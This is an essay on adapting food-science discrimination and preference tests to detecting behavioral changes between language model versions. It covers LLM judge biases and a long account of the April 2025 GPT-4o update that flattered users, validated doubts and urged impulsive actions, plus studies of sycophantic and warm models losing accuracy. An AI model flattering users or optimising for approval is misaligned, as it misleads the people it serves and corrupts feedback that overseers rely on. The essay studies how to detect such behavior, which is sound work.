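In an A-not-A test, the rater draws a line somewhere on the scale of impressions and calls everything on one side of it "old". Wichchukit and O'Mahony call this line the β-criterion and note that it differs between people and drifts over time. To remove its effect, the tester records two rates separately: H, the share of old-version answers that the rater calls "old", and F, the share of new-version answers that the rater also calls "old". Then

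d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

In Bi and Kuesten's example, a rater has an H of 90% and an F of 61%, which gives a d′ of 1.00. A much stricter rater, who says "old" for only 39% of the old version's answers and 10% of the new version's, also has a d′ of 1.00. Looking only at H would make the first rater seem far better at recognizing the old version.

In a same-different test, people usually rely on a different criterion, τ, which is how far apart two impressions must be before they say "different". This gives

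P("same" when both answers come from one version) = 2Φ(τ/√2) − 1

P("same" when they come from different versions) = Φ((τ − d′)/√2) − Φ((−τ − d′)/√2)

In Bi and Kuesten's example, respondents answered "same" to 27 of 100 matched pairs and 21 of 100 unmatched pairs. These rates also give a d′ of about 1, but the variance is 0.272, about seven times the 2-AFC's despite twice as many trials. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 2. The curve is again flat at zero, so the method is poor at detecting small updates.

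A tester who assumes the wrong criterion will calculate the wrong d′. People can also apply a β-criterion to a same-different test, by categorizing each sample and then checking whether the categories match. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe an experiment in which four tasters consistently used a τ-criterion through more than 2,000 tests each. In another, consumers who had first rated or ranked the products used a β-criterion. To find out which criterion raters use, the tester can ask how confident they are in each answer and plot H against F at each confidence level. With a β-criterion, the area under this curve also estimates the share of correct choices in a 2-AFC test.

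LLM judges also have response criteria. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the distinction between criterion and sensitivity to models that accept or reject another system's recommendations. It proposes that a longer record of the system's work makes the reviewing model more inclined to reject, without necessarily making it worse at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones. If this also holds for A-not-A tests, an update that only lengthens answers could change how readily a judge answers "old version".

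Forced-choice tests avoid this problem, but *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that they can show position bias instead, which is why testers randomize the order of the answers. Adding a "tie" option to a forced-choice test reintroduces τ as the threshold for a tie.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording of the prompt can matter. With a neutral prompt, one LLM judge stated a preference in 26% of its judgments of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero. But when one answer did meet one more requirement, the stricter prompt also reduced how often the judge picked it, from 94% to 50%, and the missed cases became ties. This looks like a stricter τ, though the researchers caution that their data cannot rule out a loss of sensitivity as well. A developer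 who wants to detect small changes should use a prompt that forces a choice, or at least keep the wording for ties the same from one update to the next.

### "Same" has to mean "from the same version"

In a triangle test of beer, the two samples from one batch taste nearly alike, but two answers from one model can differ in length, structure and even the advice they give. If the tester avoids this variation by showing one old-version answer twice, the rater can find the odd one out by matching the text, and would score 100% even if both versions were the same model. The two answers from one version must therefore be sampled separately, and "same" must mean that they come from the same version.

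This makes the raters' task much harder. Even with smells, people often find all three samples different, so Frijters recommended asking which two are most similar instead. For text, the tester also has to explain what kind of similarity counts. Two answers from different versions may recommend the same restaurant, and a rater who goes by content will pair them.

Naturally variable foods raise the same problem. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that a triangle test cannot distinguish the effect of a processing change from variation within the products. *Raw and Cooked Quality of Gilthead Seabream Fillets* asked 36 people to sort four fish fillets into two pairs by look, smell and feel. The study planned the test around a d′ of 1.2 because fillets from one batch vary so much. A difference that large between two model versions would be obvious in a directional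 test.

Language models are easier to test than fish because a tester can generate as many answers as they like. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses this to test whether a commercial service is really running the model it advertises. It defines two sources as equal if their answers have the same distribution, and checks this statistically on many samples from each. Such a test needs no raters, but detecting a difference does not by itself show whether the difference matters to anyone.

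Raters can also judge several answers at once. In a triangle test, each of the three items could be a bundle of answers to the same 20 prompts. If all the noise comes from random sampling and the rater averages perfectly, a bundle of k answers multiplies d′ by √k. With k = 20, a d′ of 0.2 becomes 0.89, which raises the expected share of correct choices from 33.7% to about 40% in the triangle test and from 55.6% to 74% in a 2-AFC test.

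Bundles are especially useful in unspecified tests, where the gain over chance grows with d′². For small differences, a bundle of k answers multiplies that gain by k, but only by √k in a directional test. If the total amount of reading is fixed, larger bundles mean fewer trials. In a 2-AFC test, the larger gain per trial and the loss of trials roughly cancel out, but in a triangle test larger bundles still improve detection. Raters can't average 20 long answers perfectly, so the real benefit will be smaller.

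Labeled examples before the test also help. Wichchukit and O'Mahony review a study of six margarines in which people did better in an A-not-A test after tasting all six than after tasting only "A". For a version pair, the tester could show raters labeled answers from each version, then ask them to classify answers to other prompts. The examples give raters a chance to discover for themselves which attribute has changed.

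### Searching first and naming second

A directional test is the right choice for a known risk, such as flattery or dangerous advice, because it can detect changes that an unspecified test would almost certainly miss. It provides little evidence about other changes. A question about flattery may well give a win rate of 50% even if the update made answers less accurate. A preference test also fixes the attribute in advance, and raters may prefer a harmful change.

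A long list of directional questions raises the risk of false alarms and can still miss changes the developer didn't think to ask about. With 20 independent questions and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter significance level for each question would lower that chance but also make small changes harder to detect.

A better approach is to look for differences in one set of answers and then test them on another. Pope and colleagues typically give a language model 20 paired samples from the two versions and ask it to describe a behavior that distinguishes the versions. A second model then receives this description and a single new answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one version or the other. It isn't told which version produced the answer. This second step is in effect an A-not-A test with ratings and a named attribute.

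*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a test closer to 2-AFC. An LLM judge gets a description of a behavior and one answer from each model, in random order, and says which answer shows the behavior more strongly or that neither shows it. The judge does not know which model the description is supposed to fit. It checks each description first on the answers the description was drawn from, to filter out inconsistent descriptions, and then on new answers.

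A model's description of a difference must be tested on new answers. A model that looks through 20 pairs for a difference will usually find one, even if it arose by chance, and testing the description on the same pairs would only confirm it. On new answers, a chance difference should disappear, while a real one can be measured with the full sensitivity of a directional test.

The search is still the weak point, because it can only find behavior that occurs in the sample and that the model detects. If the new version does something alarming in 1% of its answers, a batch of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one example, and a single example may not look like a pattern. Larger batches and repeated searches on different kinds of prompts improve the odds. For dangers the developer can already name, running a directional test on every update is safer than depending on the search.

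## When does a preference test approve a harmful change?

A preference test can approve a harmful change because raters like it. It can also miss a change that every rater notices, if about as many like it as dislike it. The raters have made no mistake in either case. The tester asked which answer they liked better, and their choices don't show whether the answers differ or whether a difference is safe.

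### Liking a difference and noticing it

Food testers treat whether people prefer one product to another and whether they perceive a difference between the two as separate questions. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, an industry standard, covers only the preference of a particular group of people. ASTM also points out that preference, unlike hue, is not a property of the product, so the result always depends on who took part.

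People can have a consistent preference between two products only if they can tell them apart, but they may tell them apart easily and like both equally. A win rate far from one half is therefore evidence of a difference. A single rater's choice is weak evidence, because people will state preferences even between identical items.

In *Assessing the bias of preference, detection, and identification measures of discrimination ability*, Buchanan and Henderson (1992) compared three questions that researchers ask in taste tests of two product formulations: which one people prefer (preference), which one is Brand X (identification), and whether the two are the same or different (detection). They stress that each question has biases that may influence its measure of people's ability to tell the products apart.

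Such biases could arise from the question the tester asks. If it is only about preference, the tester can't distinguish someone who tastes the difference but likes both products equally from someone who tastes no difference. An identification question requires people to know what Brand X tastes like. Answers to a detection question depend on each person's criterion τ for saying "different".

Preference questions may also be less sensitive in general. In *Measurement of Discrimination Ability in Taste Tests*, people distinguished two slightly different formulations best in repeated paired comparisons and worst when they ranked products by preference.

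### When preferences cancel out

Suppose an update makes a model's answers much more affirming. Half the raters like this and choose the new version in 90% of their comparisons. The other half find it cloying and choose the new version in only 10% of theirs. The win rate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the tester asked the same raters which answer was more affirming, they might well pick the new version 95% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.3.

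The two groups can differ in size. If nine raters in ten like the change slightly and choose the new version 55% of the time, while the tenth detests it and chooses the new version 5% of the time, the win rate is again 50% (0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05). A vote from someone who finds one answer slightly better counts as much as a vote from someone who finds the other answer distressing. This matters for safety because an update may mainly harm a small group, such as users in a mental health crisis.

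A tester can detect a split by having each rater judge several pairs. If raters in the first example judge ten pairs each, about 74% of them will choose the same version at least nine times. If they had no preference, only about 2% would. A "no preference" option also helps, since indifferent raters would probably use it often and raters in a divided population rarely. But if each rater votes only once and has to choose, the tester cannot tell from the votes alone whether the population is divided or indifferent.

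### When raters like the harmful trait

In an earlier example, an update made answers one standard deviation warmer and one standard deviation less accurate, and raters who weighted the two qualities equally chose each version half the time. If raters instead give warmth twice the weight of accuracy, the average gap in liking is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and the standard deviation of liking is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. The d′ for preference is then 1/2.24 = 0.45, and the new version wins 62% of comparisons.

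Accuracy has fallen just as much as before, but the update now looks like a clear improvement. If raters cannot judge accuracy at all, they give it no weight, and the win rate rises to 76%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the case in detail.

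The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

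OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and its safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. In these tests OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI's account includes no win rate, so the size of the preference is unknown.

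The A/B test was a weak check on this update because one of its measures, thumbs ratings, was also part of the training reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them, whatever else has changed.

OpenAI also has experienced staff try each new model by hand in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

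OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had good test results. It launched the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

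OpenAI then said that behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. In a statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

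The launch decision was harder than it may look in hindsight. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. AI researchers are used to trusting measurements over impressions, and when they have so many, they can easily assume that the measurements cover everything important.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

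The GPT-4o update changed several other things at once, so the case does not prove that users liked the sycophancy itself. Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy on users' preferences.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, GPT-4o wrote the affirming answers and then rewrote them in the same style to reach the opposite verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to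 treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also more willing to use the same source again. But the answers appeared to worsen their judgment. People who had discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

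Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so these results do not translate directly into a win rate. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to a preference test. They had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The versions were unlabeled and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

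The same researchers also looked for harms that build up over time. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. After each of 12 conversations, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and rated the conversation as more helpful than users of the other two did. But they reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot, 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This was a small effect on an exploratory measure. If the effect is real, a preference test would not detect it, because raters vote on an answer before the effect has had time to appear.

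However, more sycophancy does not always make people like a model more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas by changing its system prompt. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas. They rated the accurate persona lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default.

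Naveed and Fain also tested whether each persona stayed accurate when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accurate persona finished with 81.9% of answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the most sycophantic with 8.7%. An update that turned the default persona into the most sycophantic one would therefore greatly reduce accuracy under pressure, but users' ratings would hardly change. An update toward the accurate persona would make the model more accurate, but a preference test might well reject it.

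With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small preference for sycophancy. The prompts changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked how the accurate persona expressed disagreement.

The results are more consistent than they first appear, because in both experiments people were in effect comparing something like an ordinary chatbot with a less affirming one. The sycophantic chatbot of Cheng and colleagues affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do, while its counterpart disapproved of users. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model to strip affirming language from the neutral version's answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a preference test will penalize an update that reduces sycophancy than that it will reward one that makes an already agreeable model more so. That is still a serious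 bias, because a developer who relies on the test will find it hard to correct a sycophantic model.

### Warmth that brings errors with it

Raters can also approve a harmful change because it comes with something they like. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) created five version pairs to study this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to preserve the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, and human raters confirmed that the new versions seemed warmer.

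The new versions also made more mistakes. On questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

To test whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions performed about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors. The warm versions wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points. The warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways, so the link with warmth is likely but not certain.

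Standard benchmarks would have given little warning. The warm versions scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

The study did not ask raters which version they preferred, but a rough calculation shows how a preference test could approve a less accurate version. Suppose raters like the warmer style enough to choose the new version 54% of the time when they notice no error. Suppose also that they spot half of the additional errors, which affect about 7.4% of questions, and always reject the answer when they do. The new version would still win 52% of comparisons (0.963 × 0.54). Raters can recognize warmth in almost any answer but a factual error only if they know the subject or look it up. To detect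 this kind of harm, a developer needs to test the model on questions with known answers.

### Why preference tests are still worth running

Preference tests are still needed because they show whether a difference matters to the people who will use the product. A discrimination test with enough votes can detect differences that nobody cares about, such as a slight change in how often a model uses bullet points. ASTM recommends preference tests for purposes such as checking that customers will accept a cheaper recipe. The company's main risk there is overlooking a real dislike, so ASTM suggests a stricter limit on misses (for example, 1%) than on false alarms (for example, 20%). A developer who hopes that users won't mind an update could set the limits the same way.

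Preference tests also give users a say in what counts as a good answer, and users can reasonably disagree with developers about that. A colder tone or needless hedging is a fault largely because people dislike it, and no test with an answer key would detect it. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn GPT-4o was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test result was correct for most conversations but misleading for those where sycophancy does the most damage.

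User feedback also helped OpenAI recognize its mistake within days. This feedback can be consistent with the A/B results, because the people who complained may have been a minority who disliked the change strongly, and a win rate counts a strong dislike the same as a mild preference. OpenAI's plan to invite comments before a release is useful because people can explain what bothers them and how much, which they can't do with a vote.

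### What a directional question would have caught

OpenAI would very likely have detected the change in GPT-4o if it had also shown raters pairs of answers from the old and new versions and asked which answer agreed with or flattered the user more than the situation justified. OpenAI called the new version noticeably more sycophantic. Even if d′ had been 0.5, the expected win rate would have been 63.8%, and a test with 200 comparisons would have given a significant result about 97% of the time.

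People can recognize sycophancy when a tester asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the average ratings of the two kinds were 2.32 standard deviations apart. The gap depended on the question. It was 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement but only 0.46 for excitement, so asking how enthusiastic the answers sounded would have been a much less sensitive test.

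For the same reason, asking raters about flattery might have caught only part of what went wrong with GPT-4o. An answer that encourages an angry user to send a hostile message may contain no praise. The raters would also have needed prompts from users who were angry, anxious or about to do something rash. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, and isolated prompts would not have shown this.

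The choice of raters also matters. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Someone with no stake in a dispute may judge better whether an answer about it is too agreeable.

A directional question also compares the new version only with the old one, so a new version that is no more sycophantic than the old one may still be far too sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a GPT-4o version from before the update, on disputes where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

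Finally, a developer may detect a harmful change and not act on it. In November 2025, the AI company xAI reported that users chose Grok 4.1 over the previous production model in 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic. xAI also measured deception and sycophancy directly in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, the sycophancy rate rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* gives a rate of 0.23 for the version that doesn't.

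These figures do not show that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic, and the previous production model may not have been exactly the Grok 4 in the model card. But xAI had measured sycophancy directly and released the model anyway. A directional test can prevent a harmful release only if the developer decides beforehand how large an increase in the measured behavior will block the release, whatever the win rate.

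## How often do raters report a difference that is not there?

When asked which of two identical products they prefer, people usually pick one. LLM judges almost never prefer one of two identical texts, but some nearly always pick a winner between equally good answers that differ only in wording. A tester can mistake these false preferences for the effect of an update. A stricter rule for ties suppresses them but often makes the judge miss small, real changes.

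### Identical products

In a study published in 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed consumers pairs of essentially identical cigarettes, one from the start and one from the end of the same production run, and asked which they preferred. Forty percent preferred one cigarette, 40% preferred the other and 20% had no preference. The researchers repeated the experiment with four brands and 1,787 people in all, and the results agreed closely.

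A placebo pair is two identical items that raters judge as if they might differ. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave people placebo pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies, and a majority stated a preference. They use these false preferences to measure how much a test's format pressures people to prefer something. People gave slightly fewer false preferences when they rated each product on a scale. A six-point scale produced the fewest, simply because two ratings match more often when there are fewer categories.

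The current ASTM standard lets testers offer a "no preference" option or leave it out. Offering it does not stop raters from reporting differences that are not there. Compusense's *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015) notes that relatively few people choose it even when the pair is identical.

False preferences don't necessarily distort the win rate. In the cigarette study, 80% of the smokers stated a preference between two identical cigarettes, but those preferences split evenly, so each cigarette won half the time. False preferences do inflate the share of people who state a preference, so that share shouldn't be treated as the share who noticed a difference.

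Thurstone's model predicts false preferences even when the test puts no pressure on raters, because two impressions of the same product are rarely exactly equal. Raters say "no preference" only when the impressions differ by less than a threshold, τ. A 20% rate of "no preference" replies corresponds to a τ of 0.36 standard deviations of a single impression, according to the formula for "same" replies in a same-different test. In this model, people who state a false preference are reporting a real but random difference between two impressions, because their threshold is low rather than because they are careless.

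This casts doubt on the remedy of giving every rater a placebo pair and dropping those who state a preference on it. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) describe this remedy in *Paired Preference Tests* and warn that it greatly reduces the sample. At the rate in the cigarette study, it would remove four people in five. If everyone had the same threshold, the remaining fifth would be no better at judging than the others, and would only have happened to get two similar impressions. Sung and colleagues also describe using the placebo replies as a baseline for the real pair, which keeps everyone in the sample.

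### The identicality norm

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, studied more than 2,000 consumers and argued for using replies to an identical pair as a baseline, since these directly measure what to expect if nobody has a preference. Ennis and Ennis later introduced the term "identicality norm" for the expected share of people who state a preference between identical products.

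The norm has to come from raters similar to the ones being tested. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese. The Americans chose "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%. A tester who applied the American norm to Japanese raters would wrongly take a 9% rate as evidence that the raters had noticed a difference.

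With a norm, a tester can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one even if each rater votes only once. Suppose 200 people judge a placebo pair, in which the tester labels one of the two answers "new" at random, and another 200 judge a version pair.

| | Prefer old | No preference | Prefer new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pair | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Version pair | 92 | 16 | 92 |

The new version's win rate is exactly 50%. But if people saw the version pair as they saw the placebo pair, both rows should be close to their average of 86, 28 and 86. A chi-squared test measures how far the rows are from that average by summing (observed − expected)²/expected over the six cells. The sum is 11.96, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.25% of the time. All of it comes from the drop in "no preference" replies, not from the split between old and new. This suggests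 that people noticed a difference but disagreed about whether they liked it.

*Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) uses simulations to compare five chi-squared tests for this purpose. Two kept false alarms under control at ordinary sample sizes and had high power, and one of these two can also be broken down into parts, much as in the example. The paper also shows that an earlier test by Ennis and Ennis gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

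A tester who treats the norm measured from the placebo sample as exact allows for chance in only one of the two samples. If the samples are the same size, this raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 22%. If the placebo sample is ten times as large as the test sample, the risk is still 6.6%. The chi-squared test in the example avoids this problem because it treats both rows as samples.

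Thurstone's model also gives a d′ for these replies. Food scientists call a directional test with a "no difference" option the 2-AC test, for two-alternative choice, and analyze preference tests with a "no preference" option in the same way. *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2012) explains how to calculate standard errors and power for this test. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) extends the model to include placebo pairs, which helps separate response bias from a real difference.

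In this model, a small shift that all raters perceive alike barely changes the "no preference" rate. If τ is 0.36 and d′ is 0.2, the expected replies are 45.6% for the new version, 34.7% for the old and 19.8% for neither, compared with 40%, 40% and 20% for a placebo pair. Testers should therefore use the split between old and new to look for a small uniform change, and the "no preference" rate to look for a divided population.

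### LLM judges and exact copies

Usami and colleagues tested LLM judges with pairs of identical answers and called any preference between them "dark current", after the weak current that a light sensor produces in darkness. Their main study used 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that supplies better and worse answers to each prompt. Two judges compared each better answer with an exact copy of itself, once with neutral instructions and once with strict instructions to call small differences a tie. Neither judge stated a preference in any of the 102 comparisons under either set of instructions.

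Finding no false differences in 102 identical pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%, at 95% confidence. When Usami and colleagues gave the same prompts to two more judges, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, picked a winner in 2 of the 102 identical pairs under the neutral prompt. A third study with 485 new prompts and one judge again found no false differences, which lowers the upper limit for that judge to 0.6%.

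In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 ordinary identical pairs ties but picked a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs that contained only spaces. Pooling the three kinds of pair would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for ordinary pairs and 100% for both kinds of blank pair. Each kind of blank pair repeated a single prompt, so the result may not hold for other prompts. But models sometimes return nothing, for example after a technical error, and testers should remove blank answers before judging.

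### Equally good answers in different words

False preferences became common once the wording differed. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Usami and colleagues showed three judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for an answer can be distinguished from a preference for a position. The table counts pairs.

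| Judge | Preferred the same answer twice | Preferred the same position twice | Preference in one order, tie in the other | Tied twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

All three judges had called every ordinary identical pair a tie. But in these comparisons, the first two named a winner at least 99% of the time, and the third did so far less often.

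If the tester randomizes the order of the answers, a rater's preference for one position adds noise to the win rate but does not shift it on average. But if raters consistently prefer a certain wording and the update makes that wording more common, the win rate will move even though the answers are no better or worse.

Such a preference is an error if the tester wants to know which version is better, but if the tester wants to know whether behavior has changed, the rater has correctly detected a change in wording.

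### Why the placebo should be two fresh answers

An exact copy is too easy a placebo because it removes most of the variation that produces false preferences, and a judge that notices the texts are identical has no difference to report.

A better placebo for a version pair is two answers that the same version generated separately with the same prompt and settings. These answers differ in wording, length and content as much as one version's answers normally do, and the update cannot be the cause. The tester should mix these placebo pairs, unlabeled, among the real ones and collect about as many of each, because a norm from a small sample is imprecise.

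Judges will often report differences between such answers, and they may be right. If one answer happens to flatter the user and the other does not, a judge that picks the flattering one is right about the answers, but it would be wrong to conclude that the versions differ. The tester therefore needs to know whether the judge reports flattery more often in one version than in the other, and by a larger margin than in the placebo pairs. The share of pairs in which the judge reports any difference is not enough to show this.

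Placebo pairs are worth making from each version, because comparing their tie rates can reveal a change that the win rate misses. For example, an update might double the standard deviation of the judge's impressions of flattery without changing their average. If the threshold for a tie produces 20% ties between two old answers, the same threshold will produce only about 10% ties between two new ones.

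### When judges prefer answers with citations

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied the effect of telling a judge to ignore a superficial difference. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, uses answers that display citations. In 200 pairs based on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, both answers had the same content, but one also showed source labels and repeated the evidence under them. GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Nearly all the other comparisons were ties.

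When the researchers instead padded an answer with empty text, it lost to the plain answer in 92% to almost 100% of comparisons, so length was not the reason. Answers with source labels but no evidence text won 58.8% of comparisons with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but only 9.5% with DeepSeek.

Identical plain answers would not have revealed any of this. Claude and DeepSeek, the two judges that received such pairs, tied every one.

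With a strict prompt, all three judges stopped preferring citations and rated all 200 pairs as ties. To find out what else the prompt eliminated, Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 more pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step in its support. Two people independently judged the answer without citations better in 91 of the 100 pairs. The researchers then gave the pairs to five judges with five prompts of increasing strictness. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer. Nearly all the remaining comparisons were ties.

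| Judge | Pick the better answer | Don't favor citations as such | Ignore citation style | Correctness first, then support | Tie if both are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

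The results in the last column mostly reflect the judges following instructions, since that prompt told them to call a tie when both answers were correct, even if one had better support. The fourth prompt is better evidence because it explicitly allowed them to use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker. With that prompt, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma still missed between a fifth and more than half of the differences.

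The three commercial judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong, so a check with obvious errors would not have exposed the problem. A tester who wants to detect small changes therefore has to measure sensitivity with small differences.

The mildest warning worked best. In another 100 pairs, which people mostly considered tied, GPT-5.5 had chosen a slightly vaguer answer with citations 50.5% of the time. Telling it not to favor an answer merely because it looked cited reduced this to zero, as it did for Claude and DeepSeek. As the table shows, that warning lowered sensitivity by at most three percentage points.

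Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step method. The first call to the judge reduces both answers to a fixed list of facts, reasoning steps and gaps, without source labels, and the second compares the lists. With this method, the five judges picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons and never chose the one with the gap. It cost more than five times as much as a single call. The first call already records missing support, so much of the judging may happen there.

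The purpose of a test determines whether the tester should suppress a preference for citations. In another experiment, the judges compared two systems whose full answers differed only in whether they displayed citations. GPT-5.5 preferred the system with citations in 371 of 400 comparisons, while DeepSeek preferred it in 4 and rated 395 as ties. If these had been two versions of one model, GPT-5.5's ratings would have exaggerated the improvement and DeepSeek's would have hidden the change.

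### What ties can hide

Ties can also come from a coarse scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it saw both answers together and was told to call a tie only if they were indistinguishable, 3.9% tied.

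Many of the ties hid real differences. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though reference ratings favored one answer. Direct comparison picked the favored answer in 78.5% of these pairs. It did so 66.3% of the time when the reference ratings were close and 94.1% of the time when they were far apart.

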